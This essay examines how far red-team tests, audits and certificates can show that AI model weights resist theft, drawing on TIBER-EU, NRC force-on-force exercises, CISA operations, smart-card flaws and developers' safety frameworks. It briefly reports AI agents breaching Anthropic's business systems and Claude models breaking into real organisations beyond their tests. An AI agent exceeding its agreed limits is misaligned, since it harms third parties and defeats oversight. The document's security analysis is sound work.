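The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes such tests as detailed and useful, but notes that they often examine a single system in isolation. They don't reproduce a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures, it says. Larkfield's two testers would never discover that an attacker could bypass the approval software and reach the cluster from a payroll server. A red team would be more likely to discover this, because it starts from a goal, such as copying the weights, and can take any route within the agreed limits.

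Testers have better incentives than auditors in one respect. A client that pays for an attack expects findings, so testers who report nothing may look lazy. But the client also sets the limits of the test, and can exclude the systems it worries about most.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Bank regulators have developed a much more demanding test, in which testers imitate the attackers that a particular bank should expect. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The ECB modelled TIBER-EU on it in 2018, and financial institutions went through more than 100 TIBER tests in the next six years.

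Since January 2025, an EU law called DORA has required the institutions that regulators select to undergo such tests. They must do so at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), although the ECB can change the frequency for the large banks it supervises. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding rules on scope and method, and TIBER-EU explains how to apply them.

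| Stage | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The bank proposes which critical functions to test, such as payments, and hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | The testers turn at least three scenarios into a plan |
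| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack the bank's live systems |
| Review | Up to 10 weeks | Testers and defenders write their reports and go through the attack together |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | The bank reports to the authority |

A test therefore takes more than a year if the preparation uses its full six months.

The bank sets the testers at least one objective, called a "flag", for each system in the test. At Larkfield, the flag might be a harmless file stored next to the weights. The testers can get in through any part of the bank's IT, including a forgotten server that no auditor has ever examined. Only a small control team knows about the test, so everyone else, including the security staff, defends the bank as usual.

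Testers have less time than real attackers, so the control team can give them a "leg-up" when they get stuck, such as a login to the internal network. This makes sense because a theft has several stages:

P(theft) = P(gets in) × P(reaches the weights, once in) × P(copies them out, once there)

Without leg-ups, a test that stalled at the first stage would provide no evidence about the other two. Suppose a red team tries for eight weeks to get into Larkfield and fails, then receives an ordinary engineer's login as a leg-up and captures the flag three days later. Larkfield has learned that its weights are safe only as long as it keeps intruders out, and an attacker with a zero-day might get in anyway.

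A bank does not pass or fail a TIBER test. An official from the authority, called the test manager, follows the attack week by week and reads the reports from both the attackers and the defenders. The authority also receives the repair plan and a summary of the flags that the testers captured and missed, the weaknesses they found and the leg-ups they used. It learns far more about how well the bank resists attack than a customer learns from a SOC 2 report. The bank still chooses and pays the testers, but the test manager can reject unqualified ones and can invalidate a test that breaks the rules.

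At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. The attestation must include the dates, the length of the attack and any functions in scope that went untested, but not whether the testers succeeded, so a customer who saw only the attestation would not know how well the bank had done.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attacker that the operator of a nuclear power plant must be able to defend against as a condition of its licence. Its regulation 10 CFR 73.1 calls this the "design basis threat". The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They may also use a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the details secret, including the number of attackers.

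A 2005 US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test security at each nuclear power plant at least every three years with a mock assault, known as a force-on-force exercise. A team carrying laser equipment instead of live ammunition tries to reach and "destroy" a set of machinery whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. If the team exposes a serious weakness, the operator must add protection immediately.

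Unlike a SOC 2 report, a plant's licence therefore implies that the regulator has specified the kind of attacker the plant is expected to defeat, and that somebody has played that attacker in a test at the plant. A comparable licence for AI developers might require them to withstand attackers in RAND's OC3 category, and a government team with an OC3 budget would attack them every few years.

The exercises also have weaknesses. Guards know about them in advance, partly because other guards with real weapons still have to protect the plant. The industry's trade association once hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded many of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. The 2005 law required the NRC to deal with such conflicts of interest.

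The definition of the attacker also leaves out foreign governments. Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, operators don't have to design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. Defending against those attacks is a job for the armed forces. So even the clearest example of a licence tied to a stated attacker excludes the kind of attacker that AI developers have most reason to fear.

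Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and used them to sketch several options for AI. The strictest would aim to protect against state attackers and have the government run its own penetration tests. The options based on federal purchasing and on industry certification would instead rely on outside audits and vulnerability scans.

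### What CISA's red teams found

CISA also tests organisations by attacking them, and has published accounts of several operations. In one it described in February 2023, its team got into a large infrastructure organisation by phishing and moved between its sites. The organisation had a mature security programme, but its staff didn't notice the intruders, even when the team tried to set off a response. A multifactor authentication prompt kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another, but ran out of time.

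In July 2024, CISA described a 2023 operation in which its red team entered one part of a federal agency's network through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and went unnoticed for about five months. In November 2024, CISA described an operation against an infrastructure organisation, where its team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier security tester had left behind. Attackers could use such leftover tools too, which is a good reason for TIBER-EU to have testers remove their backdoors after a test.

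These cases don't give a success rate, because CISA chooses which operations to publish and wants them to be instructive. They do support part of the argument for audits. An auditor who checked patching properly could have caught the web server flaw, and multifactor authentication stopped a skilled team at one sensitive system.

### What a success or a failure proves

If a red team captures the flag, the organisation has a weakness. The result also applies to stronger attackers. If attacker B can do everything that attacker A can, and is equally willing to try, then:

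resistance(S, B) ≤ resistance(S, A)

If two consultants find a way into a company, the same route will probably work for an intelligence service, at least until the company closes it. But if the consultants fail, the intelligence service may still get in.

A few failed attacks prove little, even about attackers just like the testers. The bound for a clean sample of access requests also applies to failed attacks. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 63 per cent after three failed attacks and 26 per cent after ten. The last column of the table assumes that a bank takes a TIBER test every three years, with three scenarios each time, and that every scenario fails.

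| Failed attempts | Highest success rate still possible | Time from first test to last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | A single test |
| 10 | 26% | 9 years |
| 59 | 5% | 57 years |
| 299 | 1% | 297 years |

The tests give the bank less assurance than the table suggests, because the table treats the attempts as independent. One team usually runs all three scenarios in a test, so none of them will include a trick the team doesn't know. The bank's systems also change a great deal in nine years, let alone 57.

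A clean test is more informative if the testers found every stage hard, and a good report records this. Suppose a red team fails to enter Larkfield's network, receives three leg-ups, and the security staff catch it within a day each time. That is much stronger evidence of good security than if the team had spent all twelve weeks outside the network.

### What testers can't do

TIBER contracts forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. Testers can try to enter a building and plant a device, but only with the bank's formal consent and within the law.

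Leg-ups can make up for some of these limits. Larkfield's control team could give the testers an engineer's login, as if the testers had bribed her, and see how far they got. But the ECB advises against leg-ups that hand the testers the flag or switch off a security control. Testers in a TIBER test would therefore struggle to imitate a bribed engineer who already has access to the weights, or a bribed administrator who turns off the alarm.

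The ECB says the tests are normally run every three years because of their cost and the resources they require. Twelve weeks of testing is about 8 per cent of that time, and the ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

The gap is widest for the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, because their models would be especially valuable to a rival state.

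A red team of six that attacks for twelve weeks does about 1.4 years of one person's work. A thousand attackers working for three years do 3,000 years of work, about 2,000 times as much. A developer could afford a larger team, but it couldn't hire people who know techniques that only an intelligence service has discovered. TIBER-EU allows one scenario per test that uses methods nobody has seen yet, which helps if the testers guess well what those methods might be.

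### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral worked under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders search for and report flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

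Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the whole campaign took days, not the hours given in the headline.

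Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact details and basic account records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

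The test exposed a weakness in the business systems that a state's hackers could presumably have used too. An unnamed US official made this point to the *Washington Post*, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. But Cathedral didn't reach the weights, so the test doesn't show that a state's hackers could.

The test also does not show that the weights were safe. A tester who keeps his access to a minimum is not trying as hard as a thief, and Cathedral's access ended the day Anthropic noticed it. A thief with the same access might have stayed longer, read the messages about advanced models and used them to decide whom to approach next. Anthropic still responded faster than most victims of the state intrusions, who needed weeks or months.

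An audit limited to Claude's servers could have left out the software that let Cathedral in. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk of connecting outside applications to a company's systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that he also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

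### Could AI attackers test all the time?

Cathedral's run took hours, whereas a TIBER attack takes at least twelve weeks. A developer that can start such agents whenever it likes could test its network after every change instead of waiting three years between tests. It could then discover a forgotten account or an exposed server within a day. People would still have to check the findings and repair the flaws, but the attack itself would no longer be the expensive part.

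Daily testing would also let a company collect 59 failed attacks in two months instead of 57 years. But if the same agents try much the same things every day, those failures may be little better evidence than a single one. The company would get better evidence by varying the models, starting points and leg-ups, and by including people who think differently from the agents. Even then, the bound would apply only to attackers with abilities similar to the testers'.

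Daily attacks could also make the defenders worse at their job. If analysts at Larkfield see alarms from the test agents every morning, they may assume that a real intruder is another test. If Larkfield sets its alarms to ignore the agents, an attacker who imitates them can go undetected. Larkfield could instead let the analysts treat every alarm as real and have a small control team step in afterwards, as in a TIBER test, but this takes up the analysts' time.

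Agents can also stray outside the agreed limits, which is serious on live systems. Chowdhary notes that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during its own tests. A bank's control team can halt a human red team with a phone call and object to its plans at weekly meetings. An agent that works through the night needs technical limits on what it can reach and someone to watch it.

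Constant AI testing for ordinary weaknesses is probably worthwhile despite these drawbacks, since attackers can use the same tools. Chowdhary also cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A developer that runs similar agents against itself every day might find an exposed server before such a group does. It would learn much less about an attacker who bribes an engineer or tampers with hardware before delivery.

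## Why resistance to the most capable attackers cannot be certified

A developer can run AI attackers against itself every night, hire a red team every year and repair whatever they find. A customer might still ask for a certificate that the system would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, which RAND calls OC5. The issuer would need good grounds to believe that the attacker's chance of success over a stated period was low, though not necessarily zero. There are several reasons, some stronger than others, to think that nobody has such grounds.

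### What observation can show

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the attack that breaks it may come tomorrow. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password is safe.

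One way around the problem is to list security goals and check whether the system meets them, as an audit does. An auditor can observe whether Larkfield meets its goals. The claim that meeting them will keep attackers out is separate, and an attacker can refute it by using a method nobody listed. No observation can refute the claim that a particular goal is necessary, because that would take a system that does not meet the goal and is certain to be secure. Herley concludes that lists of security measures tend to grow, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no evidence can justify removing one.

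*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) extends the argument from observing software to analysing it. It describes nine obstacles to any guarantee of security. For example, analysts may not know which properties matter until someone exploits a missing one, and they must rely on tools and processors that have their own flaws. Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. At a hacking contest in 2024, one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, although large companies had spent decades hardening such browsers.

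Herley's asymmetry holds for amateurs as much as for states, since nobody can observe that a control will stop every amateur. Insurers can still estimate how often firms with a given control suffer ordinary break-ins, because there are thousands of firms and most victims notice. Such an estimate would be enough for a certificate. The asymmetry therefore rules out proof by observation, but not a well-founded probability, if the data exist.

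### Missing data

Most of the data on attacks by the most capable states are secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that anyone who relies on detected operations will systematically underestimate these attackers.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has copied Larkfield's weights in the past five years, and that Larkfield would have discovered such a theft one time in ten. If Larkfield knows of no theft:

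P(stolen | no known theft) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Five years without a detected breach have lowered the estimate from 50 per cent to 47. If the threat were ransomware, which victims notice 99 per cent of the time, the same record would lower it to about 1 per cent.

Secrecy also weakens the only test that Herley's argument allows for a claim that defences are sufficient, which is that a successful attack refutes it. He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. If a thief copies the weights and nobody notices, the claim is false but nobody has the evidence to refute it.

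A government could improve a certificate by basing it on classified knowledge, since its intelligence agencies know of many attacks that the public doesn't. But an agency knows mainly about its own operations and those it has caught, and it is least likely to catch a rival's best ones.

### An attacker nobody can hire

Tests could in principle replace the missing record. The US nuclear regulator specifies an attacker and has people play that role in tests, but no certifier could do the same for OC5. RAND assumes that some attack methods are still unknown to security experts, and a certifier can't include those in a test plan.

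A government could lend its own hackers, who would probably test Larkfield much harder than any commercial team. But RAND notes that using a vulnerability risks exposing it, and an agency may want to use the same one in several operations. If the agency saved its best tools for real targets, Larkfield would face something closer to OC4. A foreign service would also have found different flaws.

Attack tool prices give a rough idea of the gap between these attackers. Böhme reports that brokers offered about $2.5 million to $3 million for a tool that takes over an Android phone or iPhone and keeps control of it. Another broker later offered $20 million. An OC4 operation with $10 million could buy three such tools at $3 million each. At $20 million each, it could buy none, while an OC5 operation with $1 billion could buy fifty.

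### A system without clear limits

A certifier also has to know what to examine. At SL3, RAND already expects a developer to monitor its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a media program that the employee hadn't updated for more than two years after a patch came out. An intelligence service can also extort an engineer, get its own candidate hired, or plant a $180 USB cable that gives it remote control of a computer.

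Even very good defences can add up to a poor result when there are this many routes. If Larkfield stopped each of RAND's 38 kinds of attack 98 per cent of the time, and an attacker tried each of them once, the chance of stopping all of them would be:

0.98³⁸ ≈ 46%

This assumes the outcomes are independent, and no real operation would try everything. But a certifier would have to be confident in every defence, including those that depend on the loyalty of people Larkfield hired last week.

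At RAND's higher security levels, developers deal with this by making the system smaller. At SL4, a developer removes entry points until it can thoroughly review and test all that remain, and it builds the critical limits into hardware. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies that serve customers. This would make a certifier's task much more manageable. But people would still have to build, repair and guard the smaller system, and RAND says developers need more research before they can serve customers at SL5.

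### What RAND's experts disagreed about

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI developers, among others. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but not on what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

They also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought it would be extremely useful to cap how fast data can leave the machines, but others said a cap wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

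A compromise, which is how standards committees usually settle disagreements between experts, would hide how far apart the experts are here. If half of them put an OC5 team's chance of success at 10 per cent and the other half at 95 per cent, the average is about 52 per cent, which none of them believes. Experience would normally bring the two groups closer together, but most of the relevant experience is secret.

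RAND's weaker wording for SL5 reflects this uncertainty. An assessor who certified that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" OC5 operations would confirm only that the claim was plausible. A certificate for SL4, which "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, would be easier to defend because those operations are far more common and some are discovered.

### Smart cards and the points table

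The smart-card industry does certify products against skilled attackers. Bank cards, passports and many hardware login keys contain a secure element, a small chip that must protect the secrets stored on it even if it is stolen. Manufacturers submit these chips for evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard. An accredited laboratory attacks the chip, and a certification body reviews the results. At the top level, the chip must resist attackers with "high attack potential".

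Laboratories measure attack potential in points. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, someone finds the attack and shows that it works. In the exploitation phase, someone else follows the first person's instructions to repeat it on a different chip. The laboratory gives each phase points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, number of chips and equipment it requires. It adds points if the first phase required special test chips. If the easiest attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31 in total, the chip counts as resistant to high attack potential.

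Unlike a SOC 2 auditor, the laboratory judges the product against a defined level of attacker, but that level is low by a state's standards. If an expert with a machine worth more than €200,000 needs over a month to find an attack and over a month to repeat it, the attack scores 33 points, so a chip with that weakness can pass. RAND's OC3 attackers, with ten professionals and up to $1 million, could afford such an attack. The scale has no level above "high" to represent OC4 or OC5.

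Laboratories can also miss attacks well below the threshold, as they did with two flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The first, called ROCA, affected RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. Their product can be public because working out the primes from it should take far too long. Infineon's software chose primes with a regular structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to try. The flaw had been present in devices with Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered it.

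The researchers announced ROCA in October 2017. They had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017) reports that the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. An attacker needed only the public key, not access to the chip. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 17 days and $40,300 of rented computing, and a 1024-bit key at most 45 minutes and $76.

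*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes the other flaw. When an affected chip signs a message, the time one step takes depends on a secret number. A probe held close to the chip can pick up the difference in its electromagnetic emissions. With a few minutes of measurements, Roche could work out the secret key for an account on a YubiKey 5, a popular hardware login key, and so clone the device for that account. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level evaluations.

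Larkfield's engineers use hardware keys of this kind to reach the weights cluster. A spy who had stolen an engineer's password could borrow her key, open its case, take the measurements and return it. He could then log in with the clone. An auditor would find that the cluster had required a key and received a valid response.

By a rough count, EUCLEAK scores about 25 points on ENISA's scale.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
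|---|---|---|
| Time | Two years: 6 | About a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient, with instructions: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Number of chips | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test chips | A similar card on open sale: 2 | Not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 9 |

An official evaluator might score the attack a few points differently, but a chip with a known 25-point attack would fail at the top level. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products with certificates from Germany's cybersecurity agency apparently had the flaw. They needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software.

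Laboratories have little time to find such flaws. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take one person about three months, whereas Roche's project took two years. His basic equipment cost only about €10,000. Laboratories may also look for flaws in the same places. If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2 per cent. ENISA encourages laboratories to search for new attacks, but CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, describes the aim for top-level cards in its slides as being "resistant to known attacks".

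These evaluations still make chips much harder to attack. EUCLEAK took a specialist two years to find and requires physical access to the device. Infineon had tested a fix about three months after Roche reported the flaw. He advises people to keep using affected login keys because they still protect against phishing, a far more common attack. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Germany's online ID card was not vulnerable, although some cards contain Infineon chips.

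A secure element is also about as easy to certify as any product can be. It is small and deliberately simple, and a laboratory can buy several and destroy them in testing. If 80 evaluations of such a chip can miss a flaw, an evaluation of an AI developer's whole network will miss more.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof seems to avoid Herley's problem because it covers every case in its model, not just the cases somebody tested. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 they proved that it blocks information flows that its security policy forbids.

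About four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack on the processors that run such software. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and these guesses cause small timing differences that an attacker can use to infer secrets. Spectre broke the confidentiality that seL4 was supposed to guarantee. The proof was still correct, but its model of the computer left out how long operations take.

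Proofs can also fail because of their stated assumptions. Böhme describes a study of two processor designs with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, because a proof rules out whole classes of flaws. He recommends that developers attack a system after proving it secure, correct the model wherever an attack succeeds, and then prove it again. The amount of work involved has limited this approach, since seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that work, and an AI developer might then verify all the software that controls access to its weights.

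Someone would still have to decide what to prove, and the property they chose might not rule out every attack. For example, Larkfield could prove that nobody reaches the weights cluster without a manager's approval, but that would remain true if a bribed manager approved an accomplice.

### Accreditation for top-secret material

The process governments use to approve systems for their own secrets might seem to certify resistance to the most capable attackers, since rival states badly want to enter those systems. RAND's list of measures for SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. A US agency can't put such material on a system until an official has approved the system, a step called accreditation.

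As with a commercial cloud service, an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk of a system that holds top-secret material, though the requirements are far stricter. They include background checks on staff, guarded rooms and separate networks, and they would make model weights much harder to steal. But accreditation does not show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to break in. The official may accept a risk that nobody can measure, because analysts need the material to do their work. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

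### What a developer can state

A developer can still make a useful statement about strong attackers. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case divides one large claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

Herley's work suggests that a security claim should specify the conditions under which it holds and the evidence that would refute it. He warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which are too vague for anyone to show that the condition was met. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he recommends describing "what it would take to convince you that you're wrong".

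Larkfield might claim that, until 30 June 2027, a group of ten professionals with $1 million and six months would probably fail to copy its weights. Part of its case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights takes months | Testers failed to exceed a hardware limit on outgoing data | No other copy exists | A copy on a forgotten server |
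| One corrupt manager can't release the weights | A tester who played that manager failed | The two approvers don't work together | A release that one person completed alone |
| Staff would notice an intruder within two days | They did so in five unannounced tests | Real intruders behave like the testers | An intruder who stayed longer |

A customer can challenge any row of this table. For example, a customer who knows that the two approvers are married has reason to doubt the second claim.

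Larkfield couldn't honestly make the same claim about an OC5 team, but it could estimate what an attack would cost. Böhme suggests that a reward for reporting flaws can serve as an economic guarantee. Suppose Larkfield offers $2 million to anyone who can reach a harmless file stored next to the weights, and nobody claims the money for a year. Breaking in then probably costs more than $2 million for people who would claim such a reward.

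The effort an attack takes can also change over time. Böhme writes that for several years hackers needed only a few weeks to break the restrictions on each new iPhone. In 2022, two researchers said that the level of access that had once been enough was now only the starting point, and that the remaining work had taken them another eight months.

The reward is weaker evidence about state attackers, because an intelligence service wouldn't claim it and the rules would forbid bribery. RAND also points out that a state that has already built its tools can mount one more operation for far less than a newcomer would spend. Larkfield should therefore specify whose costs it has estimated. Even if an attack would cost a state $20 million, that would be a small price for a model that cost $200 million to train.

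The statement also needs an expiry date. Nobody can confirm that a system will resist attack forever, but a claim that ends on 30 June 2027 can turn out to be right. ENISA expects to revise its scores for equipment as tools become cheaper and computers faster, so an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable in two years.

Some changes come much faster. Bernstein and Lange published *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) less than three weeks after the ROCA attack was first announced. Their reconstruction was a case study of how quickly someone can develop an attack from a limited disclosure. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) recounts that after the EUCLEAK paper came out in September 2024, a client asked the security firm NCC Group to reproduce that attack before the year was over. Larkfield should therefore withdraw its statement early if someone publishes an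 attack on a component it relies on, if one of its assumptions fails, or if it trains a new model that a state would want much more than its existing ones.

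## What AI developers' certificates and the new laws cover

Larkfield's statement named an attacker, an end date and the evidence that would refute it. Real AI developers publish certificates for audited products and, separately, safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risk. The frameworks sometimes name the attackers the developers hope to stop.

### Certificates for products

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which audits cover each of eight products for businesses and schools. Six are in scope for SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives its latest SOC 2 period as 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. That period started the day after the previous one ended, as Schellman recommends. The portal also lists OpenAI's ISO Statement of Applicability, so a customer can ask which controls the company considered necessary.

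Anthropic lists its certificates in an article about its commercial products. According to the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), Claude's business version and API run in a production environment that a SOC 2 Type II audit covered. xAI says in *Security* (2026) that it is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and offers details to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

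| Developer | SOC 2 | Other certificates and authorisations | Published scope | Research or training systems named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type II | ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001; FedRAMP Low and Moderate; Texas Level 2 | Named products | None in the product list |
| Anthropic | Types I and II | ISO 27001 and 42001; Texas Level 2 | Commercial products | None in the article |
| xAI | Type II | Details under a confidentiality agreement | Details under a confidentiality agreement | Not publicly |

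An unreleased model isn't part of any product yet, so a list of audited products can't include it. The audits may still help protect it, for example if researchers use the same login system as the staff who run the products. After release, a copy of the weights is also on audited servers. But a rival state may want a model most in the months before its release, when customers can learn least about its security from the published scopes.

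ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, has the broadest scope in the table. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company's ISO 42001 system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". Like ISO 27001, this standard concerns how a company manages risks. Anthropic presents its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This is fair if it means that an outsider confirmed that Anthropic has a system for managing risk, but a customer could easily take it to mean that an outsider confirmed the system would stop thieves.

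Some badges don't involve an auditor. OpenAI displays one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the badge is labelled a self-assessment. The alliance's *Listings for xAI* includes a questionnaire about Grok, xAI's chatbot, in which a company answers yes, no or not applicable to questions about its controls.

### What developers claim about attackers

Anthropic has been unusually open about the attackers it doesn't expect to stop. In May 2025, it introduced protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) with Claude Opus 4, and said their security measures protect the weights against "non-state threat actors". It narrowed that promise the same month. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The second group would include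 Larkfield's manager if a foreign intelligence service bribed her.

The scope was similar in Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of that document, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-days. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently protect against them.

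ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. A system at SL3 should withstand RAND's OC3 class of attackers, which includes both crime syndicates and insiders with significant access.

Anthropic also lists ten controls that protect its weights. For example, two people must approve access, a cap limits how fast data can leave, and privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. These controls are much closer to what RAND's experts recommend than anything the SOC 2 criteria require. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but it redacted the caveats and didn't say which six controls they apply to. The redaction is sensible because the caveats could help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the cap on outgoing data has a weakness.

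Anthropic has also changed what it promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which now include security roughly at SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team make new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stopped to add protections could fall behind careless ones.

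Anthropic's own goal is more modest. It wants its weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and says it can't assure any particular level of protection against future attackers. A customer can't test that claim without knowing which attackers "most" leaves out, so the exclusions in the risk report are more informative than the goal.

Other developers make different kinds of claims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists model weight security among their common elements. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security levels aligned with RAND's, and xAI's 2025 framework aimed to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers both state and non-state actors, but in scenarios about people who might use a model to cause a catastrophe. A company can study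 that threat without estimating whether the same people could steal the weights.

According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, independent third parties regularly audit its infrastructure, including through red-team assessments, "to ensure adherence to the highest security standards". Red-team results would be better evidence of resistance to attack than a SOC 2 report if customers could learn which attackers the testers imitated, whether the testers went after the model weights and how far they got.

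### Who checks those claims

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy. Anthropic says the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". So the reviewer can find that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without considering whether a criminal group could copy the model weights. Similarly, a SOC 2 auditor can find that controls operated effectively without considering whether they would stop such a group.

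Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review the risk reports themselves. It must do so if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers would see almost everything and could publish their disagreements. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. These rules address the incentive problem better than SOC 2 does. But the expertise Anthropic requires is in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic can divide a report among specialists, so it could give the part on weight security to penetration testers, but the policy doesn't require this.

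Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

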